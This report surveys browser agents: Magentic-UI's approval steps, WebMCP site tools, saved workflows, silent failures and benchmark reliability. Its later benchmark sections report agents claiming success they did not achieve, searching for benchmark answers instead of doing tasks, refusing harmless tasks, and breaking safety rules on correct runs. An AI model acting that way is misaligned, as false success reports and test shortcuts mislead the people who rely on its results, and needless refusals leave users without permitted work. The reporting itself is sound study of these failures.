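Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe Magentic-UI, a free research prototype from Microsoft that divides the work among several agents. WebSurfer controls a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds, converts and reads files. The Orchestrator plans the task and assigns steps to these agents, and it can also assign steps to the user.

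The browser runs in a container and starts without any of the user's passwords or logins. Programs run in a separate container. But the agents share a work folder on the user's computer, so a faulty program could damage the files she puts there. If a program produces an error, Coder can rewrite it up to three times.

For the conference request, the user would upload her notes, since this browser can't see the tabs in her own. The Orchestrator first considers whether the request is clear and asks a question if it isn't. It then writes a plan in plain English and assigns each step to an agent:

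1. FileSurfer reads the conference's name in the notes.
2. WebSurfer finds the registration page.
3. WebSurfer fills in the form with the vegetarian meal, and with the work card if the price is under $200.
4. The user checks the form and submits it.

The agent doesn't start until she accepts the plan. She can rewrite, add or delete steps, or type a comment and get a new version. If she knows the organiser's web address, she can put it into step 2 to keep the agent away from resellers. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as programs, which can express more complicated procedures, but chose sentences because users can understand and change them. She can also save a plan that worked and run it again.

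While the agents work, the Orchestrator repeatedly uses the model to check whether the current step is complete and the plan still makes sense. If the registration site is down, the Orchestrator can propose a new plan, which the user must also approve. She can watch the browser beside the conversation, pause the work at any time and click on the page herself. She can, for example, solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that sites use to keep programs out) or type in a card number, then hand the browser back.

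The designers wanted the agents to interrupt the user as little as possible, so they instructed the Orchestrator to try the other agents before asking her for help. This suits a user who has stepped away, but the agents could also fail several times before asking a question she could have answered immediately.

A separate safeguard, the action guard, checks each action before it happens. The developers decided in advance that actions the user can't reverse, such as uploading a file, always need her approval and that harmless ones, such as scrolling, never do. Clicking a button could be either, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. It should let the agent click "Next page" without approval but require it for "Submit". Users can also make the system ask every time, or limit the agent to a list of approved websites.

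Microsoft tested the value of this help by having a second AI model play the user. In *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the company reports that the agents alone completed 30.3% of 162 research questions. With a simulated user who had extra information about each question, they completed 51.9%, although they asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The extra information included a human-written plan for solving the question, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. Few real users would be so well prepared. The models tested are also old now, so the increase is more informative than either score.

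### Websites that offer tools to agents

Several projects aim to let sites list the available actions for an agent, so that it doesn't have to work them out from the page. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open set of rules for listing and calling tools, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company runs an MCP server that offers its tools, and any compatible agent can look up their names and the inputs they require. In October 2025, OpenAI based its kit for building apps inside ChatGPT on MCP, according to *OpenAI wants to make ChatGPT into a universal app frontend* (Orland, 2025).

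NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, builds on MCP. A site with NLWeb accepts questions in ordinary language, such as a request for laptops under $1,000, and returns the results in a standard format. In Steiner and colleagues' shops, agents used about half as many tokens with NLWeb as with MCP tools alone, where every shop had its own format. Tripadvisor, Shopify and Eventbrite were among the first companies to adopt NLWeb.

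WebMCP puts the tools in the web page itself. When the user opens the page, its code gives the browser a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. The agent gets the list from the browser, picks a tool and supplies the inputs. The page then runs its own code in the user's existing session, so the site doesn't need a separate login for agents, and the user can see the result on the page.

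*WebMCP*, a demonstration by Google Chrome Labs, gives the agent a tool for a booking form. Without WebMCP, the agent has to make sense of more than 40 elements on the page. With it, the agent calls the "bookSlot" tool and supplies a date, a time, a name and an email address. The tool makes the booking as soon as the agent calls it. If a conference tool worked the same way, the user would have no completed form to check. To obey "stop before you submit", the agent would have to stop before calling the tool, or the site would have to offer another tool that only fills in the form.

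WebMCP moved from experiment to real products during 2026. In June, Google (2026) opened a trial in Chrome 149 that lets developers use WebMCP on live sites. In August, Shopify gave every store built with Liquid, its standard system for designing shops, WebMCP tools for searching the shop, changing the cart and going to the checkout. *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) states that shop owners do not need to install anything. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI added WebMCP support to the ChatGPT desktop app on 25 August.

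Support on the user's side is still limited. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can use site tools only in the app's built-in browser, not in Chrome, and returns to ordinary browsing when a site has no suitable tool. OpenAI also warns that tools bring new risks, including false instructions from a site, and has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before it makes a purchase or shares personal information.

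In early November, Chrome and Edge still offered WebMCP only as a trial, and the makers of Firefox and Safari hadn't decided whether to support it, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*. WebMCP is a draft by a group at the W3C, the main standards body for the web. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, stresses that the draft isn't on the W3C's path to becoming a standard and that its commands changed several times in 2026. Developers who adopt it now may have to rewrite their tools.

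A tool also gives the agent only the information its developers thought to include. InfoQ (2026) reported that early adopters found agents still needed accurate information about a company's rules and exceptions. A registration tool might list a "standard" and a "full" ticket but omit that only the full one includes lunch, which matters to someone who has just chosen a vegetarian meal.

Large platforms can bring tools to many small sites at once, as Shopify did for its shops. A small conference will probably get them when the company that runs its registration form adds them. Until the form has tools, the agent has to read it and click. *Intent to Experiment*, the notice that announced the Chrome trial, says WebMCP's developers expected site owners to start with the tasks most valuable to them.

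## How a task is saved and run again

Suppose the conference's organisers also hold a monthly workshop with the same kind of registration form. After the agent fills in the first workshop form, the user types "do the same every month". The system can send her original request to the model each month and let it choose every step again. It can have the model write a script once, then run the script without the model. Or it can save a workflow in words, such as "open this month's workshop, choose the vegetarian meal, compare the price with $200 and stop at the completed form", which the model reads each month and adapts to the page. CoScripter's scripts also looked like English, but the computer followed them literally.

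| | Fresh decisions | Fixed script | Workflow in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each run | A model call for almost every step | Close to nothing | A model call for almost every step, but often fewer steps |
| Speed | Slowest | Fastest | In between |
| Predictability | The agent may make different choices each month | The same steps every month | The same plan, with some variation in the steps |
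| When the site changes | The agent works from the new page | The script stops or uses the wrong field | The agent can adapt if the plan still fits |

A script saves much more money for a company than for someone with one form a month. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) estimated that running a five-step task 500 times would cost about $150 if an agent chose each step afresh, or about $15 if the system reused parts of earlier model calls. Having a model write a reusable script cost less than $0.10, and 80% to 94% of the scripts worked as first written. Chundru works for a software vendor, but even the $150 estimate is only 30 cents per run. Twelve workshops a year would cost $3.60, so the user has little reason to put up with a script that breaks.

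Writing a program first can be less efficient for a task that someone does only once. Baya, the system in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), took longer and used more tokens on new tasks than an agent that chose one step at a time. Reusing the program narrows or reverses that gap, but somebody has to update Baya's connection to each site when the site changes.

### When the site renames a field

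The first workshop cost $180 with tax, and the user told the agent that her $200 limit includes tax. Next month the price rises to $190 before tax, or $209 with tax. The organisers have also redesigned the form and renamed the "Total" field "Amount due". A "Subtotal" of $190 appears above it.

A script that searches for a field labelled exactly "Total" finds nothing and stops, which is inconvenient but alerts the user. A looser script, which accepts any label containing "total", finds "Subtotal", reads $190 and selects the work card. It reports no error, and the completed form breaks her employer's spending rule.

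Suppose a form's "Total" field is renamed "Amount due". If the saved workflow includes "compare the price including tax with $200", the model can work out that "Amount due" is the right field. If the workflow only has "read the Total field", the model might choose the subtotal instead. An agent that works out the steps anew each time isn't affected by the new label, because it never relied on the old one. But unless the system saved the user's answer about tax, the agent has to guess again every month whether to include it, even if the form hasn't changed.

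*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) summarises software-testing research which found that recorded scripts break mostly because a site has changed its labels or layout, while the function they need is still there. In *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), an agent that looked at the page recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

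Saved experience still loses value after a redesign. Chen and colleagues let agents learn procedures on one version of a website, then gave them the same tasks on a version with a different layout. They also added pop-ups that blocked the page. One method saved procedures as code and another saved them in words:

| Version of the site | Success with saved code | Success with saved words |
|---|---|---|
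| Original | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Redesigned | 41.8% | 41.3% |
| Original with pop-ups | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Redesigned with pop-ups | 15.8% | 16.9% |

These results don't settle whether tasks saved as code or as words cope better with change. The agents could ignore the saved code and used it less than once every three tasks on average, so they were mostly choosing steps afresh. The three models were also small or are now old, and current ones probably handle pop-ups better. But the pop-ups did more damage than the redesign, and more care over field names would not have prevented that damage.

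### Building a workflow from failed attempts

The system in *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), built on Magentic-UI, has an agent attempt a task many times before saving it. It runs the user's task five times, then generates up to three variations and runs each of those five times. For a flight search, the variations might change the city, switch from a return to a one-way ticket, or use another booking site.

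The system takes the main steps of a workflow from successful runs, along with fallback actions, which are other ways to do a step that often fails. It takes checks from failed runs. For example, if the agent once moved on with a field still empty, the system adds a line telling the agent to make sure that the field is complete. When the agent later follows the workflow, a model compares a screenshot with each check and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the agent tries the fallback actions up to three times. If they fail, the system tells the user where the agent got stuck and suggests what might help, then adds her advice to the workflow.

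The researchers tested this on fifteen tasks, each on a different public website. One was to list the next five rock concerts in New York on Ticketmaster, and another was to find the 2020 Toyota Camry with the lowest mileage at a Dallas dealer. Thirteen tasks had all three variations, but CAPTCHAs limited one of the remaining tasks to two variations and the other to one.

| What the agent had besides the request | Average success rate |
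|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.2% |
| A detailed record of a successful run | 41.4% |
| Magentic-UI's saved plan | 48.6% |
| ReUseIt's workflow without fallback actions | 50.1% |
| ReUseIt's full workflow | 70.1% |

The row without fallback actions comes from an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one part of a system to measure its effect. The agent still had the checks and could retry three times, but had to find its own way to recover. It often repeated the mistake it had just made and did barely better than an agent with an ordinary plan, so detecting a failed step helped little without a fallback action.

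The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o judged the results and a person agreed with only 78% of the 45 judgments checked. All fifteen tasks also involved looking something up. An agent can search for concerts 20 times without harm, but 20 practice registrations could produce 20 bookings. To build a workflow like this for the workshop, the system would need a test version of the form or a reliable way to stop before "Submit". Practice also takes time, and for six other tasks, all the runs would have taken between 15 and 53 minutes if done one after another.

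Finding faults without this help was slow. In an earlier study by the same team, six people each spent about 15 minutes using screen recordings and the agent's plan to work out why it had failed at three tasks. They spent about another 15 minutes writing corrections, which raised the success rate by only about five percentage points. One participant said that doing the task by hand would have been quicker.

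Nine people then compared ReUseIt with Magentic-UI's plans and with an agent given only the request. Seven found ReUseIt's messages helpful for understanding what the agent had done, and five said the same of Magentic-UI's plans. Participants offered nine pieces of advice on ReUseIt's runs and 17 on those of each alternative. One said that with the checks, "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully". Watching less carefully is safe only if the checks cover the mistake the agent makes. All nine worked at one large company and used language models daily, so they may have been better at diagnosing faults than most users.

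### Showing the agent what to do

A demonstration can include preferences that the user wouldn't think to type. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a Chrome extension that records a person's clicks, typing and page visits, along with details such as button labels. AI agents work out the person's goals from the recording and divide it into subtasks, which appear as boxes joined by lines. Each box contains written instructions for an agent that will carry out that subtask.

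The user can add, delete or reconnect boxes, edit their instructions, or re-record one part. To reuse the workflow, she types what is different this time. In the researchers' example, a user demonstrates how she compares specifications and reviews for an iPhone, then asks for the same research on a Huawei phone. The system replaces the product's name and keeps her method.

Twelve people, aged 20 to 24, tried this on three kinds of task. Each person did one task by demonstrating it, one by building the boxes by hand and one by typing a prompt for a single agent. The table counts those who were satisfied with the first result:

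| Task | Demonstration | Boxes built by hand | Typed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write social media posts about a trip | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Plan a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Research changes to visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All of demonstration's lead over typed prompts came from the social media posts, where a good result depended on the person's own tone and audience. One participant said that when you demonstrate a task, "there's some personal value judgment involved". But each group had only four people, so one or two different opinions would change this result. The boxes built by hand did at least as well as demonstration, so dividing the task into parts may have helped as much as demonstrating it. On the two harder tasks, people still gave ALLOY a higher overall rating than the typed prompt, 6.1 out of 7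 compared with 4.0.

All 12 participants adapted a demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts. But only two noticed the boxes changing while they demonstrated the task, so a wrong inference could easily get into the workflow unseen.

A demonstration also records only what happened that day. The first workshop cost $180, so a recording would show that the user chose the work card but not that there was a $200 limit. If she submitted the form while recording, the workflow might end by submitting it too. ALLOY's workflows had no conditions, so she would have to add both rules in words.

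BrowserBC, released in June 2026, turns a recorded session into written instructions that a different model can follow. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, call these instructions a skill card. The card lists the task's purpose, when to use it, the steps, signs of progress, evidence that the task is finished, common failures, ways to recover and things to avoid. BrowserBC leaves out screen positions, login details and personal text. A card for filling in forms includes instructions to find fields by their labels and use the values supplied for the new task, so the card could still work with a new layout.

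With the cards, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 tasks on copies of websites, and from 32.9% to 68.4% on 152 tasks on live sites. On the copies, the average number of actions fell from 31.2 to 22.7. The cards came from demonstrations of the same tasks, so the gains apply to repeating a task, which is what the workshop user wants. The gains may still be overstated, because the model that wrote the cards for the live sites also had the test's scoring rules.

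When the agent had to follow a card even if the page contradicted it, success on the copied sites fell to 77.5%, with ten fewer tasks completed. The benefit of the cards also depended on which model wrote them. In a test of 30 read-only tasks, a smaller model using cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77%, close to the larger model's 80%. Cards written by a weaker model, Qwen-3.7-plus, helped much less.

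BrowserBC is free to download, but installing it is hard for the people who might benefit most. According to SourcePulse's *Browser-BC by Einsia*, users have to build the extension with programmers' tools, start a server on their own computer and supply a key for a language model. The recordings stay on that computer except for what the system sends to the model.

### Failures that nobody notices

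A saved task can run to the end and still be wrong. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) describes scripts that reach the wrong page without crashing and therefore always "pass". Plain-language instructions have the same weakness, since an outdated one may produce no error to trigger a repair system, as *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out. A user who can't read the script can only check the result, and may not do even that if the task runs on a schedule.

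In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured how often programs written by AI agents detected their own failures. The agents wrote programs for playing games, managing a simulated online service and compiling a daily report from imitation apps. They also wrote checks meant to raise an alarm when a program failed. The researchers then changed the environment and ran the programs without a model monitoring them.

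The daily report is the closest of these to a scheduled web task. Sixteen programs written by Codex produced 112 failures after the changes, and the programs' checks missed 95% of them. But when the researchers used Codex again without telling it what had changed, it repaired every one.

One of the games helps explain the missed failures. A program had to steer a submarine to rescue divers, and its check confirmed that each diver it reached was added to the count. After a change, the divers swam away and the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran or reported a failure. A workshop script could miss a failure in the same way if it checked the meal only after opening the meal menu, and the menu had moved to another page.

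Codex wrote much better checks once its instructions explained that it would be called back only if a check failed. For new report programs, the share of failures missed fell from 95% to zero. In simulated ten-day runs, with a change before the fourth day, these programs kept 90% of their original success, compared with 36% for the earlier ones. Three open models given the same explanation still missed at least 84% of their failures.

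Automatic repair works well when a failure is obvious. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), about 5% of the saved programs needed repair because a website had changed, and an AI agent got all of them running again. But repairs started only after an error, an empty result or a plainly invalid answer, so the script that read $190 from "Subtotal" would not have been repaired.

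A repair can also change what a task does. If the strict script stops because "Total" has disappeared, an agent asked to get it running could change it to read "Subtotal". The script would then run without an error but break the user's rule about tax. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) lists the lack of any reference for correct behaviour as one cause of failed repairs.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested automatic repair on 216 counting tasks with kinds of fault the repair method was not designed for. The method returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, including 49 wrong repairs that it had marked as verified. A more cautious method, which gave no answer when its check failed, returned 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones. For a task that spends money, no answer is usually better than a wrong one.

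*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) recommends that people review suggested repairs before using them. A non-programmer can't review a few changed lines of code, but she could review a sentence such as "the script now compares the price before tax with $200", provided that it describes the change accurately.

### What a saved workflow should record

One way to make such mistakes easier to spot is to save four things with the steps. For the workshop, they might be:

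- **Purpose:** register me for this organiser's monthly workshop.
- **Limits:** use the work card only if the price with tax is under $200, and never submit the form.
- **Expected result:** a completed form with this month's date, a vegetarian meal and a price near $180.
- **Last checked:** 4 December 2026, when I looked through the form.

The expected result has the best supporting evidence. Cao and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number. In two games and the simulated service, it missed 7% to 9% of the failures, while the programs' own checks missed 52% to 64%. The rule works only if the system can observe the result. The workshop form shows the date, meal and price, and a price of $209 would be a good reason to ask the user.

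If a saved task includes its purpose, whoever repairs the task can check the repair against it. The evidence for recording the purpose is less direct, because the explanation that helped Codex covered the purpose of its checks, not of the whole task. Limits matter because agents break the ones a user leaves out, as AM-Bench found. BrowserBC's cards have a place for things to avoid, but its tests measured whole cards, so they don't show how much that part contributed.

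The date is the least useful of the four. A site can change the day after someone checks it, and BrowserBC's cards got good results without a date. Retesting the workflow is more useful. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that tests saved skills every six hours and withdraws those that fail until they pass again. The system uses only requests that read data, so it couldn't test whether a registration goes through. Most collections of saved skills don't retest a procedure before running it, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). For a monthly form, the agent could compare the fields on the page with the saved record before it types anything.

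The four items also don't specify which details change each month. In UseBrowser's *Skills*, the guide to a small tool that turns recordings into scripts, the user names these details and supplies test values before the tool saves anything. For this task, the details would include the workshop's date and price. The record also needs an instruction for when a check fails, since ReUseIt's checks achieved so little without fallback actions. For this user, the instruction could be "if you can't find the price with tax, leave the card blank and ask me".

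## How often agents succeed, and how consistently

A user who has the agent fill in the workshop form every month will want to know how likely each run is to end correctly. Researchers estimate this by giving agents a set of tasks and calculating the success rate, the share of attempts that end correctly. Long tasks usually have lower success rates than short ones.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, its chance of an error-free run is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps. This is about 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50.

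| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.8% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 78% |

Few registration forms take 250 steps, but agents average more than that on the long office jobs in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

Agents often do better than the figures in the first row because a wrong step needn't ruin the task. An agent that selects the chicken by mistake can notice the error when it next looks at the page and correct it. If it catches and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps stay wrong, and it completes 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 61%.

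An error that the agent doesn't notice can do more damage than the calculation allows for, because later steps build on it. If the agent opens last year's workshop page, it may fill in every field as instructed for an event that is already over. If errors are independent, an average of 99% of the steps in a 50-step task are right. If the first error ruins every later step, the average falls to about 78%, although the chance of a perfect run is still 61%.

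An agent may also say it has finished when it hasn't. *WebPageBench* (2026) uses web pages that log what happens on them, such as the date a calendar field receives. Agents declared success far more often than they achieved it, according to the logs, and the gap depended on the harness. Agents can also fail to notice that they have succeeded. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 irrelevant steps even though it completed every part of the task, and each extra step risks breaking something.

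### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because a single success rate doesn't show what a user can expect from repeated runs, researchers use two other measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

| Success per run | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
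|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |

For a flight search, pass@8 may be more useful, since failed searches do no harm and the user can keep the best result. It is little use for registrations, where the user wants every form to be right. An agent with a 90% success rate would complete a year of monthly workshop registrations without a mistake only about 28% of the time.

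That assumes the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. It might instead always complete nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth. Its success rate would be the same, but once the user knew which tasks it could do, she could rely on it completely for those tasks.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates these two agents. If p is the share of successful runs on one task, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

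consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The researchers ran each task five times, so there were six possible results:

| Successes in five runs | p | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

With more runs, a task could also score 0.64 if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, or 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent's overall consistency is the average of its task scores. An agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task scores 0.36, while one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest scores 1.

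A consistency score means little without the success rate, because an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. On the study's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency of results, while an agent that completed 50.3% scored 0.55.

These figures come from the final version of the study. The preprint's formula overestimated the variance, so any task with mixed results scored zero for consistency, whether the agent succeeded three times in five or four. The preprint's scores therefore make agents look less consistent than they were.

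### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require browsing, handling files and reasoning. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service worker. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

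They measured four dimensions of reliability. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is how well the agent copes with reworded requests, technical faults and changes in the format of data. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly the agent breaks rules.

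Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers concluded that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The comparison is a little unfair because even weak agents can score high on reliability. Failing consistently raises their score, and robustness compares each agent only with itself. Still, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same task in more ways.

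To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways without changing its meaning. They divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten requests by its accuracy on the originals. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent succeeded about a quarter less often on the rewritten requests. Most agents handled technical faults, such as an API that failed to respond, better than rewording. The workshop user has some reason to save wording that has worked before.

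An agent's confidence was a poor guide to which results needed checking. The researchers asked each agent how sure it was after it finished, then compared its confidence in successful and failed attempts. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on this comparison, where guessing would score 0.5. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but knowing that about 20% of results are wrong doesn't help much in identifying which ones are wrong.

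The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

Two benchmarks with one harness each can't represent everything people ask agents to do, and neither includes filling in forms on live websites. But the final version did fix a flaw that had let agents reach GAIA's answers through a file on the test computer and through copies online.

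In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) examined records from some of their 21,730 runs and found the same kind of shortcut. Some agents searched for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card, the mistake the conference user wants to rule out.

### From 30% to 97% on live websites

Online-Mind2Web has shaped opinion about web agents more than any other test. It has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Xue, Qi and colleagues created it because they suspected that the scores developers reported on older tests overstated what agents could do.

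Browser Use, a company that makes a harness for web agents, had claimed a success rate of 89% on a benchmark called WebVoyager. In the 2025 results on Online-Mind2Web, a harder benchmark, its agent completed 30% of tasks. OpenAI's Operator completed 61%, but most of the other agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Steel, a company that tracks benchmark results, also lists SeeAct's scores by difficulty, measured by how many steps a person needed to complete the task. SeeAct completed 60.2% of the easy tasks, 25.2% of the medium ones and 8.1% of the hard ones. This pattern is consistent with the arithmetic, though longer tasks can also be harder in other ways.

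Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard later tested newer models under standard conditions. GPT-5 with SeeAct's harness had the best result, completing 42.3% of tasks. The same model completed 32.0% with a different harness. Princeton has since paused the leaderboard to work on reliability, so it has no scores for models from 2026.

In 2026 Browser Use reported a score of 97%. Its chief executive, Müller, describes the work in a company post, *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Claude Code repeatedly changed the web agent, tested it and studied its failures. The biggest improvement came from letting the agent write programs to extract data from pages. Previously, it could only use tools such as clicking and typing. Müller told Claude Code to avoid small changes because their effects would disappear in the normal variation between runs.

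Part of the increase is real, since models improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI reported 93% for GPT-5.4 several months before its current models came out. Small models are still far behind. In *BrowserForge* (2026), an open model with 9 billion parameters reached 38.0% after extra training on web tasks.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Live websites don't report whether an agent has done what the user asked, so somebody has to judge each attempt. People are slow and expensive, so Xue and colleagues also created WebJudge, in which a language model makes the decision. It agrees with people about 85% of the time. Yutori, the maker of an agent called Navigator, had both people and WebJudge assess four agents, and Steel lists the results:

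| Agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge gave three of the agents lower scores than the other method did and gave the fourth a higher score. It also reversed the order of the two Claude models, so adding a fixed number of points can't convert one kind of score into the other.

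Browser Use measured its 97% with a third method, a judge that is itself an agent, which Browser Use adjusted to match human decisions. It built this judge to fix a problem with judges that rely on screenshots. Müller argues that they treat data as invented if the agent extracted it with code and never displayed it. That objection is reasonable, but Browser Use also used the new judge to guide the agent's automated improvement. If the judge consistently missed some kind of failure, the process would tend to produce an agent that benefited from it.

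Browser Use took some steps against this. It published its prompts, results and judgments, counted all 300 tasks and kept some test data away from the improvement process. Müller also reports spending most of the time rejecting changes that helped only with particular tasks. OpenAI published much less about GPT-5.4's 93%, leaving out the judge and the results for each task.

Scores can differ even when the runs are published. Müller's comparison gives the agent TinyFish 81%, while Steel gives it 90%. The gap between 30% and 97% is much too large for the choice of judge to explain, but differences of a few points between companies mean very little.

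### Tasks that take longer or change something

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks end with information on the screen. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies that benchmark as read-only and instead tests agents on tasks that require submitting something. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include purchases, bookings and job applications. A browser extension blocks the final request before it reaches the site, so the agent can click "Submit" without buying anything.

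OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on longer tasks. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and it checks an average of about 27 points in each. Odysseys, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 200 long tasks based on real browsing sessions (NameOcean's *Web Agents Just Met Their Match*). Steel also tracks HealthAdminBench, another benchmark for browser agents.

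Some of these scores count only fully completed tasks, while others give partial credit. The table includes figures that Entagl takes from an analysis by TestMu AI, a weaker source than a benchmark's own leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Best reported score | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBench | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Full completion | Zhang and colleagues |
| Odysseys | 44.5% | Full completion | NameOcean |
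| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | Full completion | Entagl |
| OSWorld 2.0, same system | 54.8% | Partial credit | Entagl |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 62.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Probably partial credit | Steel |
| HealthAdminBench | 51.9% (Claude Mythos 5) | Not specified | Steel |

The two kinds of score can differ so much because a task counts as complete only if every check succeeds. If an agent passed each of 27 equally important checks 95% of the time, independently, it would earn 95% in partial credit but finish only 25% of the tasks. Partial credit helps researchers measure progress, but a form with the right name, date and meal is of little use to the conference user if the agent has charged the ticket to the wrong card.

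ClawBench is the closest of these tests to the conference user's request, and its scores are low. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of its tasks, whereas OpenAI reported 93% for the same model on Online-Mind2Web. The two figures come from different harnesses and judges, and only part of the difference is due to agents being unable to do the tasks. Websites' bot defences often blocked the agents, and some agents refused harmless tasks. Others stopped before the final step, as the conference user wants hers to.

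Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished first on ClawBench and was also its judge, but it doesn't seem to have favored itself. Human reviewers passed 34.6% of its runs, slightly more than it did, and agreed with 93% of its verdicts, compared with 85% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark has only 153 tasks, so Sonnet's lead over Qwen 3.5, which completed 26.1%, could still be partly luck.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops accommodate agents, notes that failures in live tests can reflect a site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits. *Fara-1.5* (2026) repeats tasks that failed because a site blocked the browser, whereas ClawBench generally counts them as failures. Repeating them gives a better measure of the agent's skill, but not of how often users would get their tasks done, since sites can block their agents too.

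### Scores for the newest models

The models tested on ClawBench date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably do considerably better. More recent results come from ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on 24 November 2026. It has 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports 53,100 runs with 12 models. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%.

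These figures count only tasks completed in full (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). The tasks run in simulated workspaces of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and saved web pages, so the results don't show how well the models handle live sites. But the requests resemble what people type. The median request is 43 words long, and the median workspace has 188 files (張, 2026, *日常生活成AI最大考驗？*). Many workspaces also contain outdated records or accounts with similar names.

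Agents broke a safety requirement in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs with correct results, or about 10% (EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*, 2026). In one group of tasks, they recommended a duplicate or incorrect invoice payment 40.3% of the time. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed some of these failures.

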